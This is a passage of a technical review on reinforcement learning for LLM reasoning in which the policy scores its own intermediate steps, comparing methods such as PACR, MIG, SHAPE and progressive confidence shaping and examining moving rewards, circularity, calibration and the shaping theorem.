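# When a language model in training scores its own reasoning progress: moving rewards, circularity and the choice of scorer

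## Background: a policy that supplies part of its own reward

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model writes answers to questions, a program or another model grades them, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters to make well-graded text more probable. In mathematics, code and other subjects where a program can check the result, the grade usually depends only on the final answer. Some recent methods also grade each step of the reasoning, using the model in training as the scorer. A step earns reward if it raises the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The model therefore supplies part of its own reward, and every update to the model also changes the grading.

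### Rewarding the final answer

The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model in training, with parameters $\theta$. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a probability distribution over the next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. In each round of training, the policy writes several attempts at each question. It draws every token at random according to its own probabilities, so attempts at the same question usually contain different reasoning. A checking program compares each final answer with the reference answer, which is known to be correct, and returns the outcome reward $R$, which is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The optimiser then changes $\theta$, and the changed policy writes the next batch of attempts.

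The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reduces the update to one line:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the text so far and $a$ is the token the policy chose next. The gradient is the direction in parameter space that makes this choice more likely, and $\Psi$ measures how good the choice was. A positive $\Psi$ raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it.

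The raw outcome reward makes a poor $\Psi$. Wrong answers would produce no push at all, and a correct answer to an easy question would count for as much as a correct answer to a hard one. Trainers therefore use an advantage, which measures how much better an attempt did than expected. Subtracting an expectation that does not depend on the chosen token leaves the average update unchanged and makes it less noisy. One standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an additional network to predict that expectation. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the network and compares the attempts at one question with each other:

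$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If six are right, the advantages become +0.58 and −1.73, so a correct attempt counts for more when successes are rare. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero. Such a group provides no learning signal, although, as Gholipour and colleagues point out, it has used its full generation budget.

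### One number for thousands of tokens

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If the policy finds the right idea but makes an arithmetic error in the last line, the update makes the whole attempt less likely, including the right idea. The update also makes errors more likely when two of them cancel and the answer comes out right. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys work on credit assignment, the problem of working out which parts of an attempt led to its result. Attempts run from about 500 tokens on grade-school problems to 30,000 or more on hard competition mathematics.

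This evens out over enough samples, because good ideas turn up more often in successful attempts, but it can take a great many. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *OPPO*, consider an attempt of $T$ tokens of which only $k$ decide the outcome. A uniform advantage weakens the signal at those tokens by a factor of $k/T$, and the remaining tokens contribute noise. Generating samples is also the slowest part of training. In the measurements that Gholipour and colleagues collect, it takes roughly 70% to over 90% of the time for a training step when the update has to wait for the attempts to finish.

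Outcome rewards still have considerable strengths. Zhang calls the uniform advantage crude but workable for shorter attempts, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes binary outcome rewards as a "robust, hack-resistant backbone" for checkable tasks. A program that compares two answers is hard to fool. Methods that reward single steps therefore tend to keep the outcome reward and add to it. An earlier experiment in *DeepSeekMath* instead replaced the score for the whole answer with step scores. A trained model rated every step, and each token's advantage was the sum of the normalised ratings from its step onward. On a small policy of 1.3 billion parameters, GRPO did better with step scores than with one score per answer.

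### Potentials and progress

A prefix is the question together with the reasoning written so far. A potential $\Phi$ assigns each prefix a number meant to measure how close it is to a solution. The progress gain of a step is the potential after the step minus the potential before it. These gains turn a single judgement at the end of the reasoning into a reward for each step.

The natural candidate for $\Phi$ is the probability that the policy, continuing from this prefix, will end with the correct answer. Li and colleagues take this as the ideal. Suppose the policy solves a question 20% of the time. Its first step sets up the right equation, which raises the chance of success to 0.6. The second only restates the equation, so the chance stays at 0.6. Then comes a sign error (0.1), a line that catches the error (0.7) and the correct answer (1). The five gains are +0.4, 0, −0.5, +0.6 and +0.3.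 GRPO would have given all five steps, including the sign error, the same positive advantage. The gains add up to 0.8, the outcome minus the initial chance, whatever the intermediate potentials are, because each of those is added once and subtracted once. A classical theorem, which Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, credit to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), shows that adding differences of this kind to the reward doesn't change which policy is best. The theorem assumes that the potential is fixed.

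The true chance of success is hard to estimate. The policy could finish every prefix many times so that the successes can be counted, but according to Li and colleagues this requires orders of magnitude more generation. A network trained to predict success takes up memory, and human labels for each step cost money. Using the policy itself as the scorer is less demanding. Ai and colleagues cut the reasoning off at several points, make the model answer immediately several times at each, and use the share of correct answers as the potential. *PACR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to the reference answer. In one of its examples, a cubic equation, the step that introduces Vieta's formulas (which relate the roots of a polynomial to its coefficients) raises that logarithm by 4.83, making the correct answer about 125 times more probable.

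### The loop and its two problems

Call the model that assigns potentials the scorer, with parameters $\phi$. One round of training then goes as follows.

1. The policy writes a group of attempts at a question.
2. The checking program gives each attempt its outcome reward.
3. The scorer rates the prefixes of each attempt, and the differences give each step its progress gain.
4. The trainer combines outcome rewards and progress gains into advantages and updates $\theta$.
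5. If the scorer is the current policy itself ($\phi = \theta$, a live scorer), that update has changed the scorer as well, and the next round starts with a different reward for the same text.

The last item creates two difficulties. The first is nonstationarity, meaning that the reward function changes during training. Suppose that early in a run, an opening step raises the probability of the reference answer from 0.30 to 0.60. Several hundred updates later, the policy has become better at this kind of question and assigns the answer a probability of 0.55 before writing anything. If the same step still raises the probability to 0.60, its reward is now 0.05 instead of 0.30.

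*RoiRL* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Vasile, 2025) describes a starker case, test-time reinforcement learning, which uses no reference answers. The policy answers each question several times, and the method treats the majority answer as correct. When the majority shifts during training, the reward for the previous majority answer drops from 1 to 0.

Some of this movement is desirable. The ideal potential is the current policy's chance of success, so it should rise as the policy improves, and a fixed scorer's estimates would go out of date. The target for PPO's value network, which predicts future reward from a prefix, moves for the same reason. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes that developers train most reward models once and then keep them fixed, even though the policy's responses drift under optimisation. *DeepSeekMath* retrained its reward model between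 rounds on fresh samples from the policy, mixed with 10% of older data, because the old model might no longer be good enough to supervise the new policy.

The other difficulty is circularity, which would remain even if one could correct for the moving reward. An update can raise the progress reward either by making the policy write better reasoning or by changing the scores that the same reasoning gets. With a live scorer, both changes happen through the same set of parameters, and the reward does not distinguish between them.

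*No Free Lunch* (2025) studies the fully circular case, in which the reward consists only of the model's own certainty. It proves that rewarding low entropy (a narrow spread of probability over the next token) is equivalent to minimising the policy's entropy. That objective does not include correctness, and performance in the paper's training runs first rose and then fell. Progress rewards are less circular because the reference answer comes from outside, so the policy cannot choose which answer to be confident in. The policy could still become confident for a bad reason, for instance by memorising the answers to its training questions, and its reasoning would then hardly affect the score.

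A moving reward and circularity can occur separately, so fixing one may not fix the other. A critic trained alongside the policy changes during training, but it is a different model from the one it scores. A copy of the policy saved before training stays fixed, but it has the same origins as the policy and probably makes many of the same errors.

### Calibration

The potential is a probability or the logarithm of one, so its usefulness as a reward depends on whether the scorer is calibrated. A model is calibrated when the probabilities it states or implies match observed frequencies. If a scorer assigns a 0.7 chance of success to each of 100 prefixes and the policy goes on to solve 70 of them, the scorer is calibrated at that level. If the policy solves 50, the scorer is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

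Some scorer errors affect progress gains more than others. A scorer that is 0.1 too high on every prefix leaves all the gains unchanged. But if the true chance of success rises from 0.4 to 0.9 over an attempt and the scorer already gives 0.95 after the bare question, there is almost no gain left to reward. Good calibration does not guarantee a useful scorer. If the policy solves 40% of its questions, a scorer that assigns 0.4 to every prefix is perfectly calibrated, but it gives no progress reward to any step before the final answer.

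The probability's meaning also depends on which event it refers to. The chance that the policy will succeed after finishing its reasoning differs from the chance that an answer forced from it now would be correct. Halfway through a sound but long derivation, the first may be high and the second close to zero. Zhang therefore treats critics, judges and scores derived from the policy as proxies until someone has calibrated them against real continuations or interventions. Li and colleagues checked the success estimates in their own method, which accumulate evidence token by token. Using reliability diagrams (plots of assigned probability against observed frequency), they report good calibration a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through an attempt. Each diagram describes only one set of parameters, though, and a live scorer's parameters change with every update.

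### Four choices of scorer

| Scorer | Where its parameters come from | When they change |
|---|---|---|
| Live scorer | The current policy | At every policy update |
| Frozen scorer | Usually the policy as it was before training; sometimes another model | Never during the run |
| Refreshed scorer | An older copy of the policy, or an average of past versions | At intervals, or by a small amount at every update |
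| Separate critic | Its own training to predict success or judge steps | Whenever its own training updates it, before or during the run |

The same scoring formula can often work with more than one kind of scorer. Yoon and colleagues use a live scorer. Li and colleagues offer two versions of their method, one in which the policy scores itself and one in which a stronger frozen model does the scoring.

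The trainer copies the policy into a live scorer after every update and never again into a frozen one, while refreshed scorers fall in between. *When Should the Teacher Move?* (2026) describes the two usual rules for refreshing, in a related setting where the policy imitates an older copy of itself, called the teacher. Under one rule, the trainer copies the policy's parameters into the teacher every $M$ steps and leaves the teacher unchanged in between. Under the other, a moving average, the teacher's parameters move a fixed fraction of the way towards the policy's at each step.

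Separate critics fall outside that range because they learn from their own training signal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes two kinds by the source of that signal. An outcome reward model learns from a fixed set of attempts marked right or wrong, while a value network learns from the current policy's attempts, so its targets change whenever the policy does.

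## How a policy scores its own partial reasoning

A half-finished attempt contains no answer to check, so the trainer has to get one from the policy early. PACR and a related method, MIG, use the probability the policy gives the reference answer. Three others, MRT, SHAPE and progressive confidence shaping, use forced-answer probes, which stop the reasoning and make the policy answer immediately. Both kinds of score describe what the policy could answer now, not its chance of success after more reasoning.

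### PACR: the log-probability of the reference answer

PACR, the method of Yoon and colleagues, splits an attempt into steps at every newline and at every full stop followed by a space. It merges fragments of fewer than five tokens into the step before. After step $k$ the trainer appends the opening of a final answer, such as "So the final answer is", and computes

$$\ell_k = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \log p_\theta\big(y_l \mid q, H_{\le k}, y_0, y_{<l}\big)$$

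Here $q$ is the question, $H_{\le k}$ the reasoning up to and including step $k$, $y_0$ the appended phrase, and $y_1,\dots,y_L$ the tokens of the reference answer. The progress gain of step $k$ is $C_k = \ell_k - \ell_{k-1}$. The policy processes the prefix and the answer without sampling any tokens, so the score has no sampling noise.

Using the logarithm affects which steps earn the most reward. A step that raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.02 gains 0.69, the same as one that raises it from 0.5 to 1. Without the logarithm, the gains would be 0.01 and 0.5. A logarithmic score can therefore reward small advances on questions that the policy almost never gets right, but it also magnifies meaningless fluctuations between tiny probabilities.

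Yoon and colleagues feed the gains into training in two forms. Sparse-PACR takes the share of steps with a positive gain, adds a tenth of it to nine tenths of the outcome reward, and gives the whole attempt one advantage. Dense-PACR works step by step. It adds up the gains from each step onward, with a discount $\gamma$ for later ones:

$$G_k = \sum_{j=k}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-k} C_j$$

It then compares the eight attempts at a question at each step number, rescaling so that the lowest return becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The advantage of step $k$ is

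$$A_k = 0.9\,\big(R - \mathrm{mean}(R)\big) + 0.1\,\frac{G_k - \min G_k}{\max G_k - \min G_k}$$

The paper's list of hyperparameters doesn't include a value for $\gamma$. If it is 1, the sum simplifies to $\ell_T - \ell_{k-1}$, the total gain from step $k$ to the end of the attempt. A step's return then includes the contributions of all later steps as well as its own.

In a group of eight with at least one correct and one wrong attempt, the outcome term is at least 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.1125 in absolute value, and the step term never exceeds 0.1, so the step term cannot change the sign of their sum. Training therefore makes every step of a correct attempt more likely and every step of a wrong attempt less likely, and the gains affect only by how much. When all eight attempts fail, the outcome term is zero and the update depends only on the step term. Since that term is never negative, the update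 reinforces steps from attempts that all ended in a wrong answer. Yoon and colleagues chose this one-sided scale on purpose. When they instead subtracted the average return of the other attempts, so that weak steps received negative advantages, accuracy rose faster at first but levelled off lower.

The rescaling causes a different problem when the policy reasons about images. In *PDCR*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2026) found that about 31% of the steps in such attempts describe the picture and 69% reason in text, so the text steps largely determine the scale for all steps. To fix this, they compute each step's probability once with the real image and once with a white one, separate the steps that depend on the image from those that don't, and rescale the returns within each group. They report better results than with a common scale or with outcome rewards alone. However, their common scale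 pools all steps of all attempts, whereas the original PACR formula rescales separately at each step number, so their baseline differs slightly from PACR.

### PACR's results

Yoon and colleagues trained three open Qwen models on competition-style problems from the MATH dataset. Their baseline was Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide advantages by the standard deviation or losses by the length of the attempt. The first three columns of numbers show average percentage accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. The last two, calculated from the published scores, show Dense-PACR's gain on AIME24, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition, and its mean gain on the other four benchmarks.

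| Policy | Dr.GRPO | Sparse-PACR | Dense-PACR | Dense gain on AIME24 | Mean dense gain on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.7 | 42.6 | 44.2 | +10.0 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 51.0 | 52.6 | +13.3 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.6 | 55.3 | 57.6 | +6.7 | +2.1 |

The AIME24 gains amount to three, four and two problems. Without AIME24, the two Qwen2.5 models show almost no gain. Qwen3-4B still gains 2.1 points, mostly from OlympiadBench (+8.2), while its MATH500 score fell by 1.6. The paper describes all results as averages over three random seeds, but each of the nine AIME24 scores for the trained models equals a whole number of problems out of 30, which averages of three runs usually would not. The AIME24 scores may well come from single runs, in which case a difference of three problems is weak evidence of improvement.

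Yoon and colleagues also support the reward with an analysis of finished attempts by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPT-OSS-20B and other open models. Attempts with a correct final answer had a higher share of positive-gain steps than attempts with a wrong one. This is partly to be expected, because an attempt that ends by deriving the reference answer will usually have made it probable along the way. Stronger evidence comes from using GPT-5 to sort the correct attempts into coherent and spurious reasoning, since the reference answer's probability rose more steadily in the coherent ones. When GPT-5 compared pairs of steps from the same attempt, it also tended to pick the step with the larger gain as the more critical. However, the prompt asked which step made the attempt's final answer more likely, which is close to the definition of the gain. The agreement is therefore better evidence that the gain measures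 a step's influence on the answer than that a high-gain step is sound.

### What PACR's Proposition 1 proves

Yoon and colleagues give a theoretical argument as well. Suppose the policy knows the reference answer $Y$ and writes the next step $h$ with that knowledge, drawing it from $\pi_\theta(h \mid q, Y, H_{<k})$. They call this an oracle policy. Bayes' rule turns the gain of the step into a ratio of two probabilities for the same step, one with the answer known and one without:

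$$C_k = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(h \mid q, Y, H_{<k})}{\pi_\theta(h \mid q, H_{<k})}$$

The expected gain over steps from the oracle policy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. KL divergence is never negative, so the expected gain is never negative either. Yoon and colleagues conclude from this that rewarding gains steers the policy towards sound reasoning.

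A small example shows how little the proposition implies. In it, the policy writes one of two steps after a given prefix, $a$ or $b$, equally often. It gives the reference answer a probability of 0.9 after $a$ and 0.1 after $b$, so the answer's probability before the step is 0.5. The gains are $\ln(0.9/0.5) = +0.59$ for $a$ and $\ln(0.1/0.5) = -1.61$ for $b$. Conditioned on the reference answer, the policy would choose $a$ nine times out of ten, and the average gain would be 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61 = +0.37, as the proposition requires.

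During training, though, the policy writes its steps without knowing the answer. It chooses $a$ and $b$ half the time each, and the average gain is −0.51. For samples drawn this way, the same algebra gives the negative of a KL divergence, so the expected gain can never be positive. The proposition doesn't cover these samples, which are the ones the reward is used on.

The calculation also does not depend on the content of steps $a$ and $b$. The expected gain would still be +0.37 if $a$ were a false claim that the policy happens to associate with the right answer and $b$ were a valid derivation in an unfamiliar style. Because a KL divergence is non-negative for any pair of distributions, the expected gain is non-negative for every $\theta$, including a very overconfident policy or one with random parameters. The name "oracle" is therefore too strong for a distribution that reflects only the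 policy's own associations between steps and answers.

The proof also requires the probability before a step to equal the average of the probabilities after it, as 0.5 is the average of 0.9 and 0.1. This need not hold when the policy is forced to answer immediately. It might give the reference answer a probability of 0.05 before a step and 0.5 on average after it, because the step did some necessary arithmetic. Useful reasoning can therefore produce positive gains in ordinary samples, but the proof doesn't cover those gains, so the case for PACR has to rest on its experiments.

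### MIG: credit only for new records

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use almost the same score in a method called Stepwise Marginal Information Gain (MIG). The policy has to mark its own steps with numbered headings, and an attempt without valid headings gets no process reward. After each step the trainer computes the average log-probability per token of the reference answer, again written $\ell_k$. Only a new maximum earns anything:

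$$h_0 = \ell_0, \qquad h_k = \max(h_{k-1}, \ell_k), \qquad g_k = \max(0,\ \ell_k - h_{k-1})$$

Suppose the scores along an attempt are −3, −1, −2, −1 and −0.5. Plain differences would give rewards of +2, −1, +1 and +0.5. MIG gives +2, 0, 0 and +0.5, so the policy earns nothing for returning to a score it had already reached. The rewards add up to the best score minus the starting score, here 2.5. The total would still be 2.5 if a further step ruined the attempt and the score fell to −4, so only the outcome reward would reflect the failure.

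MIG measures progress at every step, but its default form does not credit steps individually. Wang and colleagues add up the gains in each attempt, normalise the totals within the group as GRPO does with outcome rewards, and apply the resulting advantage equally to all reasoning tokens. They normalise outcome and format rewards separately and apply them to the whole attempt, including the answer. Another term trains the policy to imitate its own attempts that are correct and well formed. The weights are 1 for outcome and format, 0.01 for MIG and 0.001 for imitation. For questions with images, a gate shrinks the process and accuracy rewards if the policy assigns the answer almost as high a probability with a blank picture.

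One variant assigned credit to individual steps. With the imitation term left out of both versions, it averaged 64.4% on text benchmarks, against 64.9% for the uniform version. Wang and colleagues rightly don't read much into a half-point difference between single runs. But the comparison directly tests whether finer credit helps, which was the reason for scoring steps, and it showed no benefit.

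On eight datasets, each with its own training run of a 3-billion-parameter model, the full method always beat GRPO. The gains ranged from 2.2 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems (81.0 to 83.2), to 11 points on a set of Chinese science questions and on its English counterpart. A second experiment trained on broad data and tested on other benchmarks. At 7 billion parameters the text average rose from 70.8 to 73.5 and the average on image tasks from 63.7 to 65.5. The 3-billion-parameter models underwent a more detailed comparison:

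| Training signal at 3B | Text average | Image-task average |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 60.1 | 50.5 |
| Outcome and format | 63.9 | 54.2 |
| Likelihood of the reference answer after the complete reasoning | 60.5 | 49.8 |
| MIG and format, without outcome | 63.0 | 52.1 |
| Full method without imitation | 64.9 | 53.0 |
| Full method | 65.1 | 59.0 |

In the row without the outcome reward, the policy learns from its own score and gets no reward for a correct answer. On text, it improves about three quarters as much as it does with outcome training, and on image tasks less than half as much. The training is still supervised, because the score uses the reference answer and the format reward remains. The results suggest that the score carries real information about good reasoning but is a poorer guide than checking the answer.

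The image results are harder to credit to MIG. Without the imitation term, MIG combined with the outcome reward and visual gate scored 53.0, below the 54.2 from training on the outcome reward alone. The full method's score of 59.0 therefore depends heavily on imitation. Each of these figures comes from a single run.

Wang and colleagues also compared the score with the model's chance of success, which it is meant to reflect. At 225 intermediate points in attempts at 84 GSM8K problems, they let the model finish the reasoning 32 times and counted the successes. The rank correlation between $\ell_k$ and the success rate was 0.62 (1 would mean identical order), against 0.25 for the position of the step in the attempt. This relation is useful but loose, and the problems were easy, with short solutions. In a timing test, scoring lengthened each update by only 7%.

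### MRT and SHAPE: counting correct answers

A log-probability is computed for one exact string, but the same number can be written as 8/5 or 1.6, and a policy that is about to write one form may give little probability to the other. When Wang and colleagues scored up to five equivalent forms of each answer and took the best score, accuracy on MATH rose slightly, from 60.5% to 61.4%. Forced-answer probes avoid the problem because the program that checks final answers can also check early answers.

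Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (MRT), which Qu and colleagues introduced in 2025, is an early method of this type. As Ai and colleagues describe it, MRT divides the attempt at delimiters such as newlines. At each boundary $s_k$ the policy answers $m$ times, and the potential is the share of correct answers:

$$\Phi(s_k) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i, \qquad A_k = R + \alpha\,\big(R - \Phi(s_k)\big)$$

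Each $r_i$ is 1 or 0, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the bonus. A correct attempt earns the largest bonus for segments that began when the policy could not yet answer. The formula does not include the potential at the end of the segment, so a segment that lowers the potential receives the same advantage as one that raises it, provided both start at the same level. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, describe MRT differently. They say it splits the text at words like "Wait", picks one boundary at random for each training example, and rewards the difference in immediate-answer accuracy with and without that block. That would be an ordinary progress gain. Both descriptions come from papers that propose competing methods, and they cannot both be accurate for the same version of MRT.

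Ai and colleagues put the potential at the end of the segment back into the formula. Their method, SHAPE, cuts attempts at points where the policy was very uncertain about the next token, on the theory that these mark decisions. It uses 8 segments for policies of 1.5 billion parameters and 16 for one of 4 billion. At each boundary the policy answers eight times, with at most 16 tokens per answer. The advantage of segment $k$ is

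$$A_k = R + \alpha\,\big(\gamma_k\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big), \qquad \alpha = 0.3$$

The factor $\gamma_k$ falls from 1 towards 0.9 as the segment gets longer. Before multiplication by $\alpha$, a very short segment that lifts the potential from 5/8 to 7/8 receives a shaping term of 0.25, and a long one receives 0.16. A long segment that leaves the potential at 7/8 loses 0.09, so the penalty for text that adds nothing is larger once the policy can already answer. There is little room to lower the floor of 0.9. With a factor of 0.875, a long segment that completes the solution, from 7/8 to 1, would receive nothing, and with a lower factor it would be penalized. Accuracy did collapse with a floor of 0.7. SHAPE also scales each token's advantage by how uncertain the policy was at that token compared with the rest of the segment.

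Ai and colleagues trained three policies with GRPO, their own implementation of MRT, and SHAPE. The table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and the average length of an attempt in tokens.

| Policy | GRPO | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1% (6,111) | 51.9% (4,632) | 54.7% (4,165) |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6% (5,416) | 57.1% (4,238) | 59.4% (3,765) |
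| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% (9,650) | 74.2% (8,295) | 77.5% (7,404) |

These measurements are steadier than PACR's, because each AIME problem received 32 attempts and every benchmark about 1,000. Repeated attempts reduce testing noise but don't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated, and the paper reports no spread across runs. MRT shortened the attempts in all three cases but raised accuracy in only one. SHAPE improved both length and accuracy, using 1.17 times the training resources with eight segments.

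Each potential in SHAPE is a rough estimate. If the policy's true accuracy at a boundary is 0.5, an estimate from eight answers has a standard error of 0.18, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.25. Many of the gains that SHAPE rewards must be about as large as this error. The errors average out over thousands of attempts, much as they do for outcome rewards, but a single gain is weak evidence about its segment.

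The method also assumes that progress from a low potential matters more than progress from a high one. In roughly 410,000 transitions recorded during training, the same gain in potential was associated with a larger increase in final success when it started low (a slope of 0.65) than when it started high (0.55). But before fitting the slopes, Ai and colleagues removed transitions that started low and fell to zero, which makes the difference harder to interpret.

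### Progressive confidence shaping: rewarding the path

Gai and colleagues start from the observation that reasoning tended to contain more logical flaws when the model settled on its final answer early. They had two 32-billion-parameter models answer questions from four reasoning benchmarks, and used forced answers to measure how early each attempt settled. Another model, o3-mini, checked the reasoning for flaws. On a benchmark of commonsense questions, attempts that settled early contained 0.47 flaws on average, compared with 0.17 for the others. The difference was smaller on the remaining benchmarks, for example 2.78 against 2.50 on graduate-level science. This is a reason to discourage attempts in which the policy seems to know its answer before it reasons.

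Their method, progressive confidence shaping, probes every attempt at six points, from 0% to 100% of its length. No step boundaries are necessary. At each point the policy answers ten times, and the shares of correct answers form a path $c = [c_1, \dots, c_6]$. The penalty compares early values with late ones:

$$P = \eta\,\langle c, w\rangle, \qquad w = [0.5,\ 0.3,\ 0.1,\ -0.1,\ -0.3,\ -0.5]$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying each value by its weight and adding the products. The trainer subtracts $P$ from the GRPO advantage of every token in the attempt.

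Consider two correct attempts. In one the share of correct answers rises gradually, [0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1]. In the other it jumps at once, [0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1, 1]. Both go from 0 to 1, so their total progress is the same, and a reward that only added up the gains could not tell them apart. With $\eta = 1$ the penalties are −0.70 and −0.53. Subtracting a negative penalty gives a bonus, so the gradual path does better. The formulas of MRT and SHAPE also favour it once one adds up their terms over the five segments, leaving out $\alpha$:

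| Rule | Gradual path | Early jump |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of plain differences in potential | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MRT bonus $R - \Phi(s_k)$ | 3.00 | 1.30 |
| SHAPE, with $\gamma_k = 0.9$ in every segment | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Progressive confidence shaping, bonus | 0.70 | 0.53 |

The last two rows match by coincidence. In the formula Ai and colleagues print for MRT, the intermediate potentials do not cancel when the terms are added up, so the MRT row contradicts their remark that the potentials cancel.

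The weights discourage early certainty, but they only roughly reward gradual progress. When the penalty is rewritten in terms of gains, a gain in the first fifth of the attempt earns 0.5 per unit, and gains in the following fifths earn 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The best possible path is therefore a sudden jump in the middle, [0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1], rather than a steady rise, and it earns a bonus of 0.90. A policy that finds the answer in the first fifth gets the same bonus as one that finds it in the last.

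The largest effect appeared on Countdown, a puzzle in which the policy must combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target number. Many equations can be correct, so there is no single reference string, and the natural score is a count of correct answers. Gai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on an easy and a hard version. On the easy version, accuracy rose from 79.2% under plain GRPO to 81.4% with their method. On the hard version, it rose from 19.1% to 61.1%, and the share of attempts in which o3-mini found a flaw fell from 93.5% to 45.5%.

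Partial credit could explain this, since a wrong attempt also earns a bonus if some of its forced answers were correct. Gai and colleagues therefore ran a version that applied the term to correct attempts only, and accuracy was still 24.0 points above plain GRPO. So partial credit accounts for a good deal of the 42-point gain but not all of it. The remainder isn't purely an effect of penalising early certainty, because the term also gives correct attempts some extra weight. The penalty is near 0 for a correct attempt that could answer from the start, and negative, which acts as a bonus, for one that got there more slowly.

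The baseline looks like a failed run. Plain GRPO solved only 24.0% of the puzzles with 128 attempts at each, hardly more than the 19.1% it solved with a single attempt. The policy had apparently stopped trying different things. With shaping, it solved 81.2% with 128 attempts. The appendix also puts the accuracy of plain GRPO on the hard puzzles at about 30%, which would shrink the gain to around 31 points, and the paper gives no spread over repeated runs. The small size of the shaping term makes the gain harder to explain. On the hard version $\eta$ was 0.01, so the bonus for our gradual path would be 0.007, while outcome advantages are around 1. The term matters most where all attempts in a group fail and the outcome advantage is zero, but that cannot explain the ablation, in which failed attempts received no bonus. Both results would fit if a small bonus kept the policy from collapsing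 early in training, but nobody has tested this.

Elsewhere the gains are modest. On science questions, accuracy rose by 4.1, 2.9 and 5.8 points for Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. On 500 hard mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 32.2% to 35.1%. The 1.5-billion-parameter version solved 43.3% of the AIME 2025 problems within 64 attempts, up from 36.7%, and 16.7% of a second competition set, HMMT, up from 10.0%. Both sets have 30 problems, so each gain is two problems. Gai and colleagues chose the training checkpoint by its performance on HMMT, which makes the HMMT result a less independent test.

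### Which parameters do the scoring

All five methods use the policy as the scorer, but the papers differ in how exactly they define that scorer. Within one round of training, the version of the policy that wrote the attempts can differ from the version the optimiser is currently changing. The trainer also may or may not detach the score, that is, treat it as a constant when computing the gradient.

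| Method | Scorer | Treatment in the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| PACR | A model with parameters $\theta$; which of the two versions is unclear | Not stated |
| MIG | The current policy, with new scores before each update | Detached |
| MRT, as Ai and colleagues describe it | The policy, by sampling answers | A count of correct answers has no gradient |
| SHAPE | The policy that writes the attempts, by sampling answers | A count of correct answers has no gradient |
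| Progressive confidence shaping | "The model" at that training step | No gradient on Countdown; not stated for mathematics and science |

The last row has two entries because Gai and colleagues sampled answers only on Countdown. For mathematics and science, they saved time by reading the probability of the correct answer directly. PACR and MIG do the same but take the logarithm.

If the trainer does not detach probability scores, the optimiser can raise them directly by making the reference answer more probable after whatever reasoning precedes it. Wang and colleagues detach their scores because the scoring pass would otherwise become a second, hidden form of supervised training on the answers. The PACR paper does not specify whether its scores are detached. Its formulas fit the usual practice of treating advantages as constants, but a reader who wants to reproduce the method has to assume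 this. Detaching removes only the direct gradient through the score, because a live scorer still changes with every update.

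## What a changing scorer does to the training objective

A live scorer's rewards change with every update, but this need not affect what the policy learns. If the trainer adds up the progress gains to the end of each attempt and counts the final potential as zero, the scores cancel out of the average update, whichever model they come from. The MRT formula, as Ai and colleagues print it, has this form. PACR, MIG and SHAPE depart from it in different ways, each of which makes the objective depend on the scorer.

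### The shaping theorem

Extra rewards for intermediate progress can speed up learning, but they can also teach the wrong thing. If a policy earned a bonus whenever its confidence rose and lost nothing when it fell, it could collect bonuses by going back and forth. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. For a step from state $s$ to state $s'$, the trainer can safely add

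$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$ is any function of the state and the discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, any other change can make an inferior policy look best, unless one knows more about the task.

In reasoning, the state is the prefix and each step adds text to it. Let $\Phi_0$ be the potential of the bare question and $\Phi_k$ the potential after step $k$. Over an attempt of $T$ steps the extra rewards add up to

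$$\sum_{k=1}^{T}\gamma^{k-1}\big(\gamma\,\Phi_k-\Phi_{k-1}\big)=\gamma^{T}\Phi_T-\Phi_0$$

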